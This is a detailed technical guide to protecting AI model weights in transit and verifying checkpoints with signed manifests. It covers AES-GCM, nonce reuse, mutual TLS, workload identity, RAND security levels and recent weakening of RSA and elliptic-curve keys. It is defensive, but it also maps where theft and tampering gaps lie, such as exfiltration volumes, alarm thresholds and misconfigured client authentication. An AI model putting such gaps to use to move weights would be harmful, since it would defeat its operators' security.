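# Encrypting AI Model Weights in Transit and Verifying Checkpoints with Signed Manifests

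## Model weights on a network and the cryptography that protects them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold almost everything the model has learned. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and their files can total terabytes. These files often move from the training cluster to storage, from storage to the servers that answer users, and sometimes between data centres. Encryption in transit stops anyone who intercepts the files from reading them. A signed manifest lists every file with its cryptographic hash, so the receiving machine can detect an altered file before it loads the model.

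A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the optimizer state, the extra values a training program needs to resume where it stopped. The software splits a checkpoint into shards so that many machines can write and read them in parallel, which is faster than handling one enormous file. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, or 400 shards of 5 gigabytes. The optimizer state can make the checkpoint several times larger.

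Anyone with a complete copy of the weights has, for practical purposes, the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that also defines five security levels for protecting weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs. According to RAND, the thief would also need only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's layers, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The owner cannot recall the stolen copy, limit its use or monitor it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A copy with missing shards is less useful because a model does not work without some of its layers,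 but a skilled thief might be able to retrain the missing parts, so an incomplete copy is not reliable protection.

### Three attackers

An eavesdropper can copy traffic without changing it, using a tap on a fibre cable or a switch port configured to duplicate traffic. The tap can be brief, because 2 terabytes take only 40 seconds to transmit at 400 gigabits per second. Encryption does not fully stop this attacker, who can record the encrypted traffic and wait for a way to read it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries already do this, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

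The in-path attacker can also alter packets, drop them, insert new ones or resend old ones. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) expect attackers to intercept and tamper with traffic when a company trains one model across several sites, because connecting the sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure. They say that someone could also intercept training data or manipulate weights within a single data centre, through its virtual networking software.

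The storage attacker can write to the storage from which servers load a model. The attacker may be an administrator or an outsider with an administrator's password, and doesn't need to interfere with network traffic. If the attacker replaces a shard on disk, even a perfectly encrypted connection will deliver the replacement intact.

### Encrypting a shard and detecting changes to it

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data, usually with the AES algorithm. In the mode relevant here, AES generates a keystream, a run of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender combines the keystream with the data by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. For example, a weight of 0.5 is 00110000 in a common eight-bit number format. If the keystream is 11000101, the ciphertext is 11110101. The receiver generates the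 same keystream and applies XOR again to recover 00110000.

Encryption that provides only secrecy does not stop an in-path attacker from altering weights. The first bit in this format is the sign, so an attacker who knows nothing about the key can flip the first bit of the ciphertext, and the receiver will decrypt 10110000 (−0.5) instead of 00110000 (0.5).

Authenticated encryption closes this gap by sending a tag along with the ciphertext. The receiver recomputes the tag with the key and throws the message away if the two differ. AES-GCM, the most common form, works on blocks of 16 bytes:

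```
C[i] = P[i] XOR AES(K, N, i+1)
T    = GHASH(H, A, C) XOR AES(K, N, 1)
```

K is the key, P[i] is a block of the data, C[i] is the matching block of ciphertext and T is the tag. N is the nonce, a number that the sender uses for only one message. A is any data the sender wants to authenticate but not encrypt, such as a packet header. GHASH treats A and the ciphertext as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at H, a secret value that both sides derive from K.

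The nonce need not be secret, but it must never repeat under one key, because the same key and nonce produce the same keystream. Suppose a second weight, −0.75, encoded as 10110100, is encrypted with the keystream from the example above, giving the ciphertext 01110001. An eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts gets 10000100, which is the XOR of the two weights, since the keystream cancels out. If the eavesdropper already knows the first weight, perhaps because it comes from an openly published model that the company then trained further, they can compute the second. Reusing a nonce does even more damage to the tag, because XORing the two tags cancels the term AES(K, N, 1) and leaves a polynomial equation in which H is the only unknown. An attacker who solves it can forge tags for other messages under that key.

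Senders therefore usually take nonces from a counter. A transfer of 2 terabytes in 16-kilobyte records uses about 122 million nonces, far fewer than a 96-bit nonce allows. Restarts are a more likely cause of failure. A machine restored from an old snapshot with the same key and an old counter value will repeat nonces without triggering an error. Using a new key for every session avoids this.

AES itself remains secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack that one of the company's models helped find against a reduced version of AES. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the attack works against seven rounds of AES-128, whereas the full cipher has ten.

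### Agreeing on a key

Key exchange lets two machines that have never communicated before agree on a shared key, even if an eavesdropper reads everything they send. In the classic version, both machines use the same public numbers, such as 23 and 5. The storage server secretly picks 4, computes 5⁴, and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 4. The loading server secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. Each server then raises the number it received to its own secret power and divides by 23 again. Both 10⁴ and 4³ leave a remainder of 18, which is the shared result. The eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 4 and 10, but with numbers of realistic size, there is no known practical way to compute the shared result from them.

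The in-path attacker can still defeat this exchange by running it separately with each server, then reading the traffic while relaying it between them. Neither server can detect this because the arithmetic doesn't identify the other party, so they need signatures to verify each other's identity.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length value. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing 32-byte hashes is enough to check whether two 5-gigabyte shards are identical. But the expected hash has to come from somewhere the attacker cannot write, because a storage attacker who finds it in the same folder as the shard can replace both.

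A digital signature prevents the storage attacker from replacing both a shard and its hash undetected. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A release engineer computes the hash of a shard and signs it with the private key. The loading server hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. The attacker can still change the shard and recompute the hash, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new hash without the private key.

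The server must also know whose public key it holds. A certificate binds a name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority that both sides trust. When a loading server connects to a machine named storage-7, the machine presents its certificate and signs the key-exchange messages with its private key. An in-path attacker can copy the certificate, which is public, but cannot produce the signature without the private key. This protection depends on the authority keeping its own private key secret. The security executive Avesta Hojjati said of the web that "one key can affect millions of sites", in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). In a cluster with a private authority, anyone who steals the authority's key can impersonate any machine.

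### The public-key algorithms in doubt

The security of key exchange and signatures depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, and in December 2026 the hardness of some of these problems came into question. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and they did not name any algorithm. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers too. NIST (2026) also remains confident in those standards after assessing separate research by Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought the migration of their own systems forward to the first half of 2027.

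Which algorithms are weak has to be inferred. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) reasoned from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, X25519 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collected other hints that support the same conclusion but warned that they may not be accurate.

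Someone building protections now can act on the inference with modest effort. The post-quantum replacements are ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* describes a hybrid key exchange, X25519MLKEM768, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. An attacker has to break both parts, so the exchange stays secure if only X25519 fails. Firefox also supports post-quantum authentication for organisations that run their own certificate authorities, though no publicly trusted authority offers it yet. For systems that cannot change quickly, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

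Key exchange should come first, because an eavesdropper who records a transfer today and breaks its key exchange in three years obtains the AES key and can decrypt the weights. A forged signature helps an attacker only while some machine still trusts the signing key. Signatures are therefore less urgent, but only slightly so if Valsorda is right.

### Replay

A valid packet remains valid when it is resent. Suppose the control plane (the services that command the machines) sends the authenticated message "load checkpoint 41" on Monday. By Friday the operators have found a fault in checkpoint 41 and moved to 42. If an in-path attacker resends Monday's message unchanged, its authentication tag will still verify.

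To prevent replay, the sender numbers each message and includes the number in the data covered by the authentication tag. A receiver that has already accepted message 1,020 discards a second one with that number. Packets can arrive out of order, so receivers commonly keep a window of recent numbers and reject anything older. New keys for each session prevent the replay of messages recorded in earlier sessions. These measures don't stop an attacker with access to storage from putting back last month's checkpoint with its genuine signature. To detect that, the loader must check the checkpoint's version against the expected one.

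### Hop-by-hop and end-to-end protection

When a storage server sends a shard through switches 1, 2 and 3 to a loading server, the shard crosses four cables. With hop-by-hop protection, each cable has its own key, and every switch decrypts the traffic, selects the next cable and encrypts the traffic again with that cable's key. With end-to-end protection, only the two servers hold the key, and the switches forward ciphertext.

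| Where the attacker sits | Hop-by-hop only | End-to-end only |
|---|---|---|
| On a cable | Sees the size and timing of traffic and its outermost addresses | Sees size, timing and the addresses of both servers |
| In control of switch 2 | Reads the weights and can alter them unnoticed | Sees size, timing and addresses; the receiver detects changes |
| In control of either server | Reads the weights and can alter them | Reads the weights and can alter them |

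Hop-by-hop protection is only as strong as the least secure switch on the path, and one unencrypted cable on a four-cable path exposes the whole shard. End-to-end protection hides the weights from the switches but reveals more about which machines are communicating, and an observer can easily interpret a 2-terabyte flow between a storage server and an inference cluster. The two can be used together, but neither prevents someone who controls a switch from dropping packets.

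Checking which machines hold the keys shows where end-to-end encryption stops in a real system. If a gateway in front of the storage server decrypts the traffic, protection ends at the gateway, even if the design document describes the encryption as end-to-end.

### What encryption and signatures leave open

Encryption in transit does not protect weights on a compromised endpoint. The loading server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so whoever controls that server can read them from memory. Guo and Tomlinson describe several ways to compromise a server below the operating system, including through the small management processor on its motherboard, which can change boot settings and install firmware. They also note that an accelerator can leak one customer's data to the next if its memory isn't cleared. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted and isolated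 inside protected hardware while a program uses it.

Encryption can help a thief who is already inside the network, since an outgoing encrypted connection hides the stolen shards from the company's monitoring. It cannot hide their volume, however. RAND regards the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, and Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on how fast data may leave a high-security site. At 100 megabits per second, 2 terabytes take about 44 hours to transfer.

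A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. The signature will still verify if someone poisoned the training data, a chip silently miscalculated during training, or an engineer signed the wrong checkpoint. Testers have to judge whether a model is safe to run before anyone signs it.

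## Listing the paths weights take and setting a requirement for each

A company can encrypt only the routes it knows about, and one missed route can be enough for a thief to steal the weights. RAND warns that weights can still be stolen from an otherwise well-protected system if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. The first step is therefore to list every route that carries weights or commands that control them, along with the protection each route has and the protection it needs.

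### The example model

The example from here on is the 2-terabyte (TB) model with one trillion weights, also called parameters. Its developer stores each parameter in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Many training updates are too small to register in BF16, so the training program also keeps a more precise 32-bit (FP32) master copy. Adam, a common optimizer, adds two running averages per parameter, called moments, which track how the parameter has been changing.

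| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights | 2 | 2 TB | 40 s |
| FP32 master weights | 4 | 4 TB | 80 s |
| Two Adam moments | 8 | 8 TB | 160 s |
| Full training checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | 280 s |

The times assume one fully used link with no overhead. Clusters usually write checkpoints over many links at once, which is faster.

A thief can ignore the moments and may not need all 2 TB of the weights either. Models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, so RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will take only that much. For this model, that comes to 500 GB, which takes 10 seconds to transfer at 400 Gb/s.

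### Following the model from training to serving

During training, the scale-up fabric connects the accelerators within a server or rack through short, fast links such as NVLink. The scale-out fabric, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects the servers. Much of its traffic uses RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards copy data between machines' memories without the CPUs handling it. Security software running on those CPUs may therefore be unable to monitor any of this traffic.

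How many weights cross these fabrics depends on how engineers split the model. In fully sharded training, each accelerator stores a slice of every layer and fetches the other slices just before it needs them. If the slices are spread across all the servers, a tap on one server's links can collect almost the whole model in a single training step. In pipeline training, each server keeps its own layers and passes on intermediate results, so the same tap may collect no weights. The inventory should record which method is in use, because changing the method to speed up training can also change how much of the model an eavesdropper could collect.

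The cluster also writes checkpoints to storage. At one checkpoint an hour, the example model produces 336 TB of this traffic a day. Reads are common too, because a failed job often restarts from its last checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures in large AI data centres as daily and sometimes hourly.

Reinforcement learning adds a path that is easy to overlook. Inference machines run the model on practice tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training machines adjust the weights and send out the new version. If they send one every ten minutes, each copy of the model on the inference side receives 144 updates of 2 TB a day, or 288 TB. The updates may go straight from one machine's memory to another's without being written to a file. A check that runs when a server opens a checkpoint file would then miss them.

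Uploads and downloads are north-south traffic, which enters or leaves a cluster. The company might upload an earlier model to a rented cluster, download the finished weights to the servers that answer users, or deliver them to a customer that runs the model on its own premises. Guo and Tomlinson place a data transfer node, a gateway between outside and inside storage, at this boundary. If the gateway decrypts and re-encrypts the weights, the inventory needs two entries, one for each side.

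Transfers between regions are similar but larger and more regular. When the company serves users from several regions or trains one model across several sites, the weights leave the building on cables that another company may own and that pass through unguarded places.

Control commands determine which checkpoint a server loads and where it sends a copy, though they carry no weights themselves and take up only kilobytes. They come from job schedulers, from the software that starts and stops programs across the cluster, and from the tools that operate each server's management processor. An attacker who can forge these commands can make the cluster send the weights to a destination of the attacker's choice without breaking any encryption.

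### Drawing up the list

It is easier to start from the copies of the model than from a network diagram. For every copy, on disk or in memory, the engineers ask what wrote it and what can read it. Each answer is a flow. An entry for checkpoint writes might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Route | Training servers to object storage |
| Contents | Full checkpoint, 14 TB, hourly |
| Devices on the way | Network cards, two layers of switches, storage gateway |
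| Where the weights are readable | Training servers and storage gateway |
| Who holds the keys | Storage team |
| Who can alter the result | Storage administrators |
| Current protection | TLS as far as the gateway; disk encryption behind it |

This entry already reveals two problems. The gateway can read every checkpoint, and the storage administrators can replace one.

The engineers should then compare the list with a week of traffic records and storage access logs. These will often reveal flows that nobody mentioned, such as backups, automatic replication to a second region, caches on local disks and copies that a researcher made for an experiment. RAND expects companies at its second security level and above either to block copies that break their rules or to search for them regularly. An alarm for unexplained transfers should count the combined size of small transfers and go off well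 below 500 GB, because an alarm set at 2 TB would miss a 4-bit copy.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds for weights on the move |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption over untrusted networks such as the internet |
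| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | No readable weights over public or unencrypted channels; encryption by default for network traffic |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No new encryption rule; several people, including a senior executive, must approve full copies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; a hardware limit on data leaving the protected area, for example 5% of the weights' size per year |
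| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network that releases at most 50 gigabytes a month, or in specialised tamper-proof hardware |

RAND offers these as benchmarks for calibration, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply on SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available.

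The levels also cover only theft. RAND acknowledges that protecting a model from alteration matters but leaves it out of scope, so a company could meet every measure in the table and still load a checkpoint that someone had tampered with.

At SL4, the limit for the example model is 5% of 2 TB, or 100 gigabytes a year, which a 400 Gb/s link could transfer in two seconds. Reinforcement learning moves 288 TB a day, far more than this limit allows, so the training machines and the inference machines they update have to sit inside the same protected area. At SL5, the monthly allowance adds up to 500 gigabytes in ten months, enough for a 4-bit copy, although RAND also requires several people to review anything that leaves. For a model of this size, a limit set as a share of the 4-bit copy would be safer than a fixed number of gigabytes.

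RAND's approval rule for SL3 is also awkward for reinforcement learning, because no executive can approve 144 copies a day. RAND does allow a predetermined number of copies within the access control system. The practical solution is to approve the list of receiving machines once and require a new approval whenever someone adds a machine.

### Two drafts from 2026

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into specific requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators and wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is a preliminary draft (version 0.1), and no company is obliged to follow it. It adds to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and covers only measures that take years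 to prepare, such as buildings and new hardware, so a company that met all of it would still lack many of the controls SL5 needs.

The draft is broader than RAND's levels in one respect, since it aims to protect models from alteration and disruption as well as theft. It describes a network with no outside connections, in which machines that need direct access to the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave is confined to one facility and has a physical limit on outgoing data, which Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set. They require encryption on the links between accelerators and between sites, and transfers above the limit go by encrypted physical media.

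The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson is at an earlier stage and much less specific. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September; no final version had appeared by early December. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to separate work. It is meant to analyse threats and help prepare later guidelines, so it gives an engineer little to test a system against.

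Its division of the data centre into four zones is the most useful part for an inventory. The computing zone trains and runs models, the data storage zone holds datasets and checkpoints, the access zone connects to the outside, and the management zone configures and monitors the rest. Uploads, checkpoint writes and control commands cross between zones, where the company can place a gateway that checks identities and keeps logs. Traffic between servers or accelerators stays inside the computing zone and usually doesn't pass through a gateway.

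Guo and Tomlinson warn about interception on links between sites, but they don't say how to encrypt those links. They call for end-to-end encryption when they discuss regulated data, but they never mention TLS, IPsec or MACsec in their analysis or recommendations.

### Where the guidance is silent or disagrees

Sources largely agree that traffic leaving the cluster needs protection. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from US security agencies, recommends using the latest version of TLS for data in transit, encrypting stored weights, and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to hold them. RAND's online guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also calls for encryption at rest and in transit but doesn't specify a protocol. The European standards body ETSI requires AI computing platforms to protect data sent to and from authorised parties, according to Help Net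 Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

The requirement is much less clear inside the cluster. Read literally, RAND's SL2 rule against sending readable weights over unencrypted channels covers every InfiniBand cable and NVLink connection. That would put encrypted accelerator links at the second-lowest level, whereas Thiergart and colleagues treat them as a measure for the highest level, one that companies must plan with chip makers years ahead. RAND probably did not intend the literal reading, since its examples of encryption by default are SSH, HTTPS, Wi-Fi encryption and similar protocols for ordinary networks. Still, a company that claims to meet SL2 should say which reading it uses, because an outsider could reasonably assume the stricter one.

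The agencies' advice to use TLS is also not enough for RDMA traffic, which bypasses the software that normally applies TLS. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models, and found that the standards rely on inspection points that accelerator fabrics do not have. The think tank recommends adapting SP 800-53 rather than writing a new standard, and treating the management network as one of the most sensitive in the building.

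Researchers also disagree about whether weights should travel between sites by network at all. Guo and Tomlinson describe training across several data centres as an established practice with risks to manage. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between Weight Enclaves and list as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker. The two positions are compatible if the stricter rule applies only to models that need SL5, but a company planning a second site has to decide early whether it will train such models there.

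There is less guidance on tampering than on theft. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from and that nobody has changed it. SC Media's *AI data security best practices outlined by CISA and partners* reports that other guidance from US and partner agencies recommends hashes and quantum-resistant signatures for training data. The same methods work for checkpoints. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption that detects changes in transit, and signatures on all code that runs on the accelerators. Neither measure would detect a shard that someone replaced in storage. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that existing standards do not sufficiently cover checkpoint integrity and advises companies to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

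The repeated weight updates in reinforcement learning receive almost no attention. Thiergart and colleagues mention distributed reinforcement learning only as a speculative example of training that might work with one physical delivery a day, so a company that sends updates every ten minutes has to write its own rule.

### A requirement for each flow

The table below fills these gaps with judgement where the guidance offers none. The minimum is meant for criminal groups and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, and the stronger option for state attackers. It uses several terms:

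- **Mutual TLS** is TLS in which client and server both prove their identity with certificates.
- **IPsec** encrypts and authenticates IP packets between two endpoints or gateways.
- **MACsec** encrypts and authenticates Ethernet frames on a single link.
- **An anchor** is a record of a signed manifest's hash, kept where someone able to alter the checkpoint storage cannot change it.
- **Attestation** is signed evidence from hardware of what it is and what software it is running.

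The minimum requirement for traffic between servers and between accelerators relies on physical security, because many existing clusters cannot encrypt these links without new hardware. This does not satisfy a literal reading of SL2, so the inventory should list each unencrypted link as an exception and name the person who accepted the risk.

| Flow | Main attacker | Minimum protection | Stronger option |
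|---|---|---|---|
| Upload and download | Eavesdropper or in-path attacker on an outside network | Mutual TLS with hybrid key exchange; signed manifest checked on arrival | Encrypt shards before sending, so that gateways handle only ciphertext |
| Control commands | In-path attacker, or someone with a stolen administrator account | Mutual TLS on a separate management network; protection against replay | Two-person approval for any command that copies weights; attestation of the receiving server |
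| Checkpoint writes and reads | Storage attacker; eavesdropper on the storage network | Encryption in transit and at rest; signed manifest checked before loading | Keys that the storage system never holds; an anchor for each manifest |
| Transfer between regions | Eavesdropper on long-distance cables | IPsec or MACsec on all traffic leaving the site | End-to-end encryption between servers inside the encrypted link; physical media for SL5 |
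| Server to server | Someone who taps a cable or controls a switch | Dedicated network in a locked, monitored area | End-to-end encryption between the servers' network cards |
| Accelerator to accelerator | Someone with physical access to the rack | Locked racks and regular inspection | Hardware encryption of each link, with attestation |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | In-path attacker, or an unapproved machine posing as a receiver | Approved list of receivers; authenticated encryption; a version number and hash for every update | Automatic signature on every update; training and inference machines inside one protected area |

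## Mutual TLS for model transfers and control traffic

In ordinary TLS, as used on the web, only the server has to prove its identity, so anyone can connect. A model registry, the service from which inference servers fetch weights, also has to verify each client's identity, which is why the table above sets mutual TLS as the minimum for transfers and control commands. Both ends run ordinary network software, so a company can usually add mutual TLS without new hardware.

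### The handshake, message by message

Suppose an inference server connects to the registry to download a 5-gigabyte shard. The current standard, by Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, puts the messages in this order:

1. The inference server sends a ClientHello with a random number, the TLS versions and ciphers it supports, and its half of the key exchange.
2. The registry answers with a ServerHello, which contains its choices and its own half of the key exchange. Both sides can now compute the session keys, and they encrypt everything that follows.
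3. The registry sends EncryptedExtensions, a set of minor settings, and then a CertificateRequest, which asks the inference server for a certificate. An ordinary web server leaves this request out.
4. The registry sends its Certificate, then a CertificateVerify, which is a signature over the whole handshake so far, and then a Finished message, which is an authentication code over the same material.
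5. The inference server checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the name in it is the registry's, and that the signature and the code are correct.
6. The inference server sends its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished, followed by its request for the shard.
7. The registry makes the same checks on the inference server before it answers.

The signature covers both sides' key shares, so an in-path attacker who runs a separate key exchange with each side can't pass off a signature from one exchange as valid in the other. The authentication code in the Finished message lets the two sides detect smaller edits to the handshake, such as removing a stronger cipher from the ClientHello.

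After the handshake, TLS splits the data into records of up to 16 kilobytes and applies authenticated encryption to each. With AES-GCM, one key can safely protect about 24 million full-size records, or 389 gigabytes, so a single connection carrying all 2 TB would have to change keys five times. The latest revision of the standard made these key changes compulsory. If each shard has its own connection, every connection stays well below the limit.

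Client authentication also depends on how the registry is configured. A client without a certificate can answer the CertificateRequest with an empty Certificate message, and the standard says the server may still continue the handshake. Many TLS libraries therefore have separate settings for requesting and requiring a client certificate. If the registry only requests one, a client without a certificate can still connect. A server can also start sending data before the client's certificate arrives. As Rescorla points out, that data goes to an unauthenticated peer, so the registry should send nothing about its models until it has authenticated the client.

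Session resumption is another weak point. A client can reconnect faster by using a secret left over from an earlier session, but then neither side sends a certificate. The secret can last up to seven days, so an inference server may still be able to reconnect after an operator withdraws its access or its certificate expires. A registry of weights should turn resumption off, since a full handshake takes almost no time compared with a 5-gigabyte download. Control services should also refuse 0-RTT data, which a resuming client sends along with its first message, because an attacker can replay it.

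### Identity and permission

A completed handshake identifies the connecting workload (a program or job, as distinct from the machine it runs on) to the registry. TLS does not determine whether that workload is authorised to have the weights. Rescorla leaves even the interpretation of certificates to the application's designer. A registry that accepts every valid certificate from the company's certificate authority in effect authorises every workload in the company.

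The registry needs a list of permissions, and it should refuse any request that the list does not cover:

| Workload | Read weights | Write weights | Read model names and sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat inference | Released versions only | No | Yes |
| Training run 42 | Its own checkpoints | Its own checkpoints | Yes |
| Safety testing | All versions | No | Yes |
| Monitoring | No | No | Yes |

The inference server also needs a rule to fetch weights only from a server with the registry's identity. Otherwise the monitoring service, which holds a valid certificate, could pose as the registry and deliver altered shards.

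Access is harder to control when a service acts on someone else's behalf. When a researcher asks the job scheduler to copy a model, the registry receives the scheduler's certificate, and the scheduler may have permission to read everything. Anyone who can get the scheduler to make a request then gains its access. The scheduler should pass on signed proof of who asked, and the registry should check both that person's permissions and the scheduler's. The registry can also enforce two-person approval by refusing a copy until it has received two such proofs from different people.

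### Giving workloads their identities

Public certificate authorities check who controls a domain name, which does little to distinguish the chat service from a researcher's notebook. Companies therefore run a private certificate authority. Its root key stays offline and signs certificates for one or more intermediate keys, which sign the workloads' certificates.

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads. A name looks like `spiffe://lab.example/serving/chat`, where the first part identifies the company's trust domain and the rest identifies the workload. The name doesn't include the machine, so it stays the same when the scheduler moves the program. SPIRE, the best-known software for issuing these identities, consists of a central server and an agent on each machine. The agent first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider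 or a key in the machine's security chip. When a program requests a certificate, the agent uses the operating system to identify the process, its user and its container. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the agent creates a key pair and the server signs the certificate, so nobody has to copy a password or private key onto the machine.

SPIRE's developers call these checks attestation, but the checks on programs rely on operating system reports that hardware does not sign. An attacker with full control of a machine can therefore obtain every identity registered for programs there. Administrators can limit the damage by registering each workload only on the machines that should run it, so that an attacker who controls a monitoring machine cannot obtain the registry's identity.

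SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and its agents renew them halfway through. For 10,000 workloads, one server can easily issue the roughly six certificates a second this requires. Keeping the certificate authority available is harder. If it fails just before a renewal is due, the workload's certificate has 30 minutes left, compared with 12 hours for a 24-hour certificate on the same schedule. Companies that choose hourly certificates need a second issuing server that they know works.

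Certificates that expire after an hour give real but limited protection against leaked keys. A key found in last month's backup or on a discarded disk is useless because its certificate has expired. The company also doesn't have to rely on revocation lists, which many programs never check. But a thief who steals an inference server's current key can download the whole example model well within the hour.

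### Choosing keys for the certificates

An attacker can obtain an authority's private key without stealing it by working it out from the public key. For RSA keys, this means splitting a large number into its two prime factors. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September. It was the second record in 16 days. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), Weis, who works at Anthropic, used idle GPUs, the processors that also train models, and concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets.

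The costs of the preceding record support that conclusion. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition spent about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, on an 862-bit number. Lu used no new mathematics. AI agents helped to adapt existing software for an established method, the general number field sieve, to GPUs, and this cut the cost of its most expensive stage about tenfold. The work the method needs for a number n grows roughly as:

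```
work(n) ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))
```

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 78 times as much work as the 862-bit number, or around 1,000 GPU-years and $32 million at Lu's prices. The formula leaves out terms that matter at this scale, and Weis has reportedly estimated about 2,000 GPU-years. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that Weis used up to 2,048 GPUs for RSA-896. That many GPUs could break a 1,024-bit key in about a year on the higher estimate, and companies that train frontier models have far more. A 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times more work than a 1,024-bit key, so it is out of this method's reach.

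Attacks on 1,024-bit keys have since become cheaper. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported two improvements in November, one of which applies to factoring many keys of the same size together. The Russian-language report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) says each additional key costs about 30 times less to factor than with earlier techniques.

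The other improvement forges signatures without factoring the key. An earlier attack of this kind took 1,380 core-years for a 1,024-bit key. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, had played it down because it worked only on signatures without padding, the fixed data that signers normally add. DeepMind's agents found a version that works on padded signatures if the attacker controls about half of the signed block. In a certificate signed with a 1,024-bit key, a SHA-256 hash fills only a quarter of the block, so factoring is still the main danger for certificates.

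Nobody should issue 1,024-bit keys today, but factory-installed certificates on server management processors, which can reinstall a machine's software, may still use them. Operators can find these keys by connecting to every management address and recording the key size in the certificate. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately, which is reasonable advice for a management processor that doesn't support larger keys.

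The December warnings make the decision whether to use P-256, the elliptic curve that many private authorities use, more pressing. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will reject public certificates if any authority above them uses a P-256 key. Google also urges website operators to move their own servers' keys off the curve. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted about 23% of unexpired web certificates under such authorities, most of them issued by Google's own authority, which Hurst founded. Google's willingness to disrupt its own authority is some evidence that the weakness is serious. However, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi sees no sign that browser makers believe anyone can break P-256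 in practice today.

Chrome's rule exempts private authorities, so it won't force a company to change the one inside its cluster. The company should still change it, starting with the root and intermediate keys. A root key often lasts ten years, and an attacker who breaks it can impersonate every workload until the company replaces it. A workload's own key is less urgent because it can't be used for impersonation after an hour. The new keys can be P-384, 3,072-bit RSA or, where both ends support it, ML-DSA.

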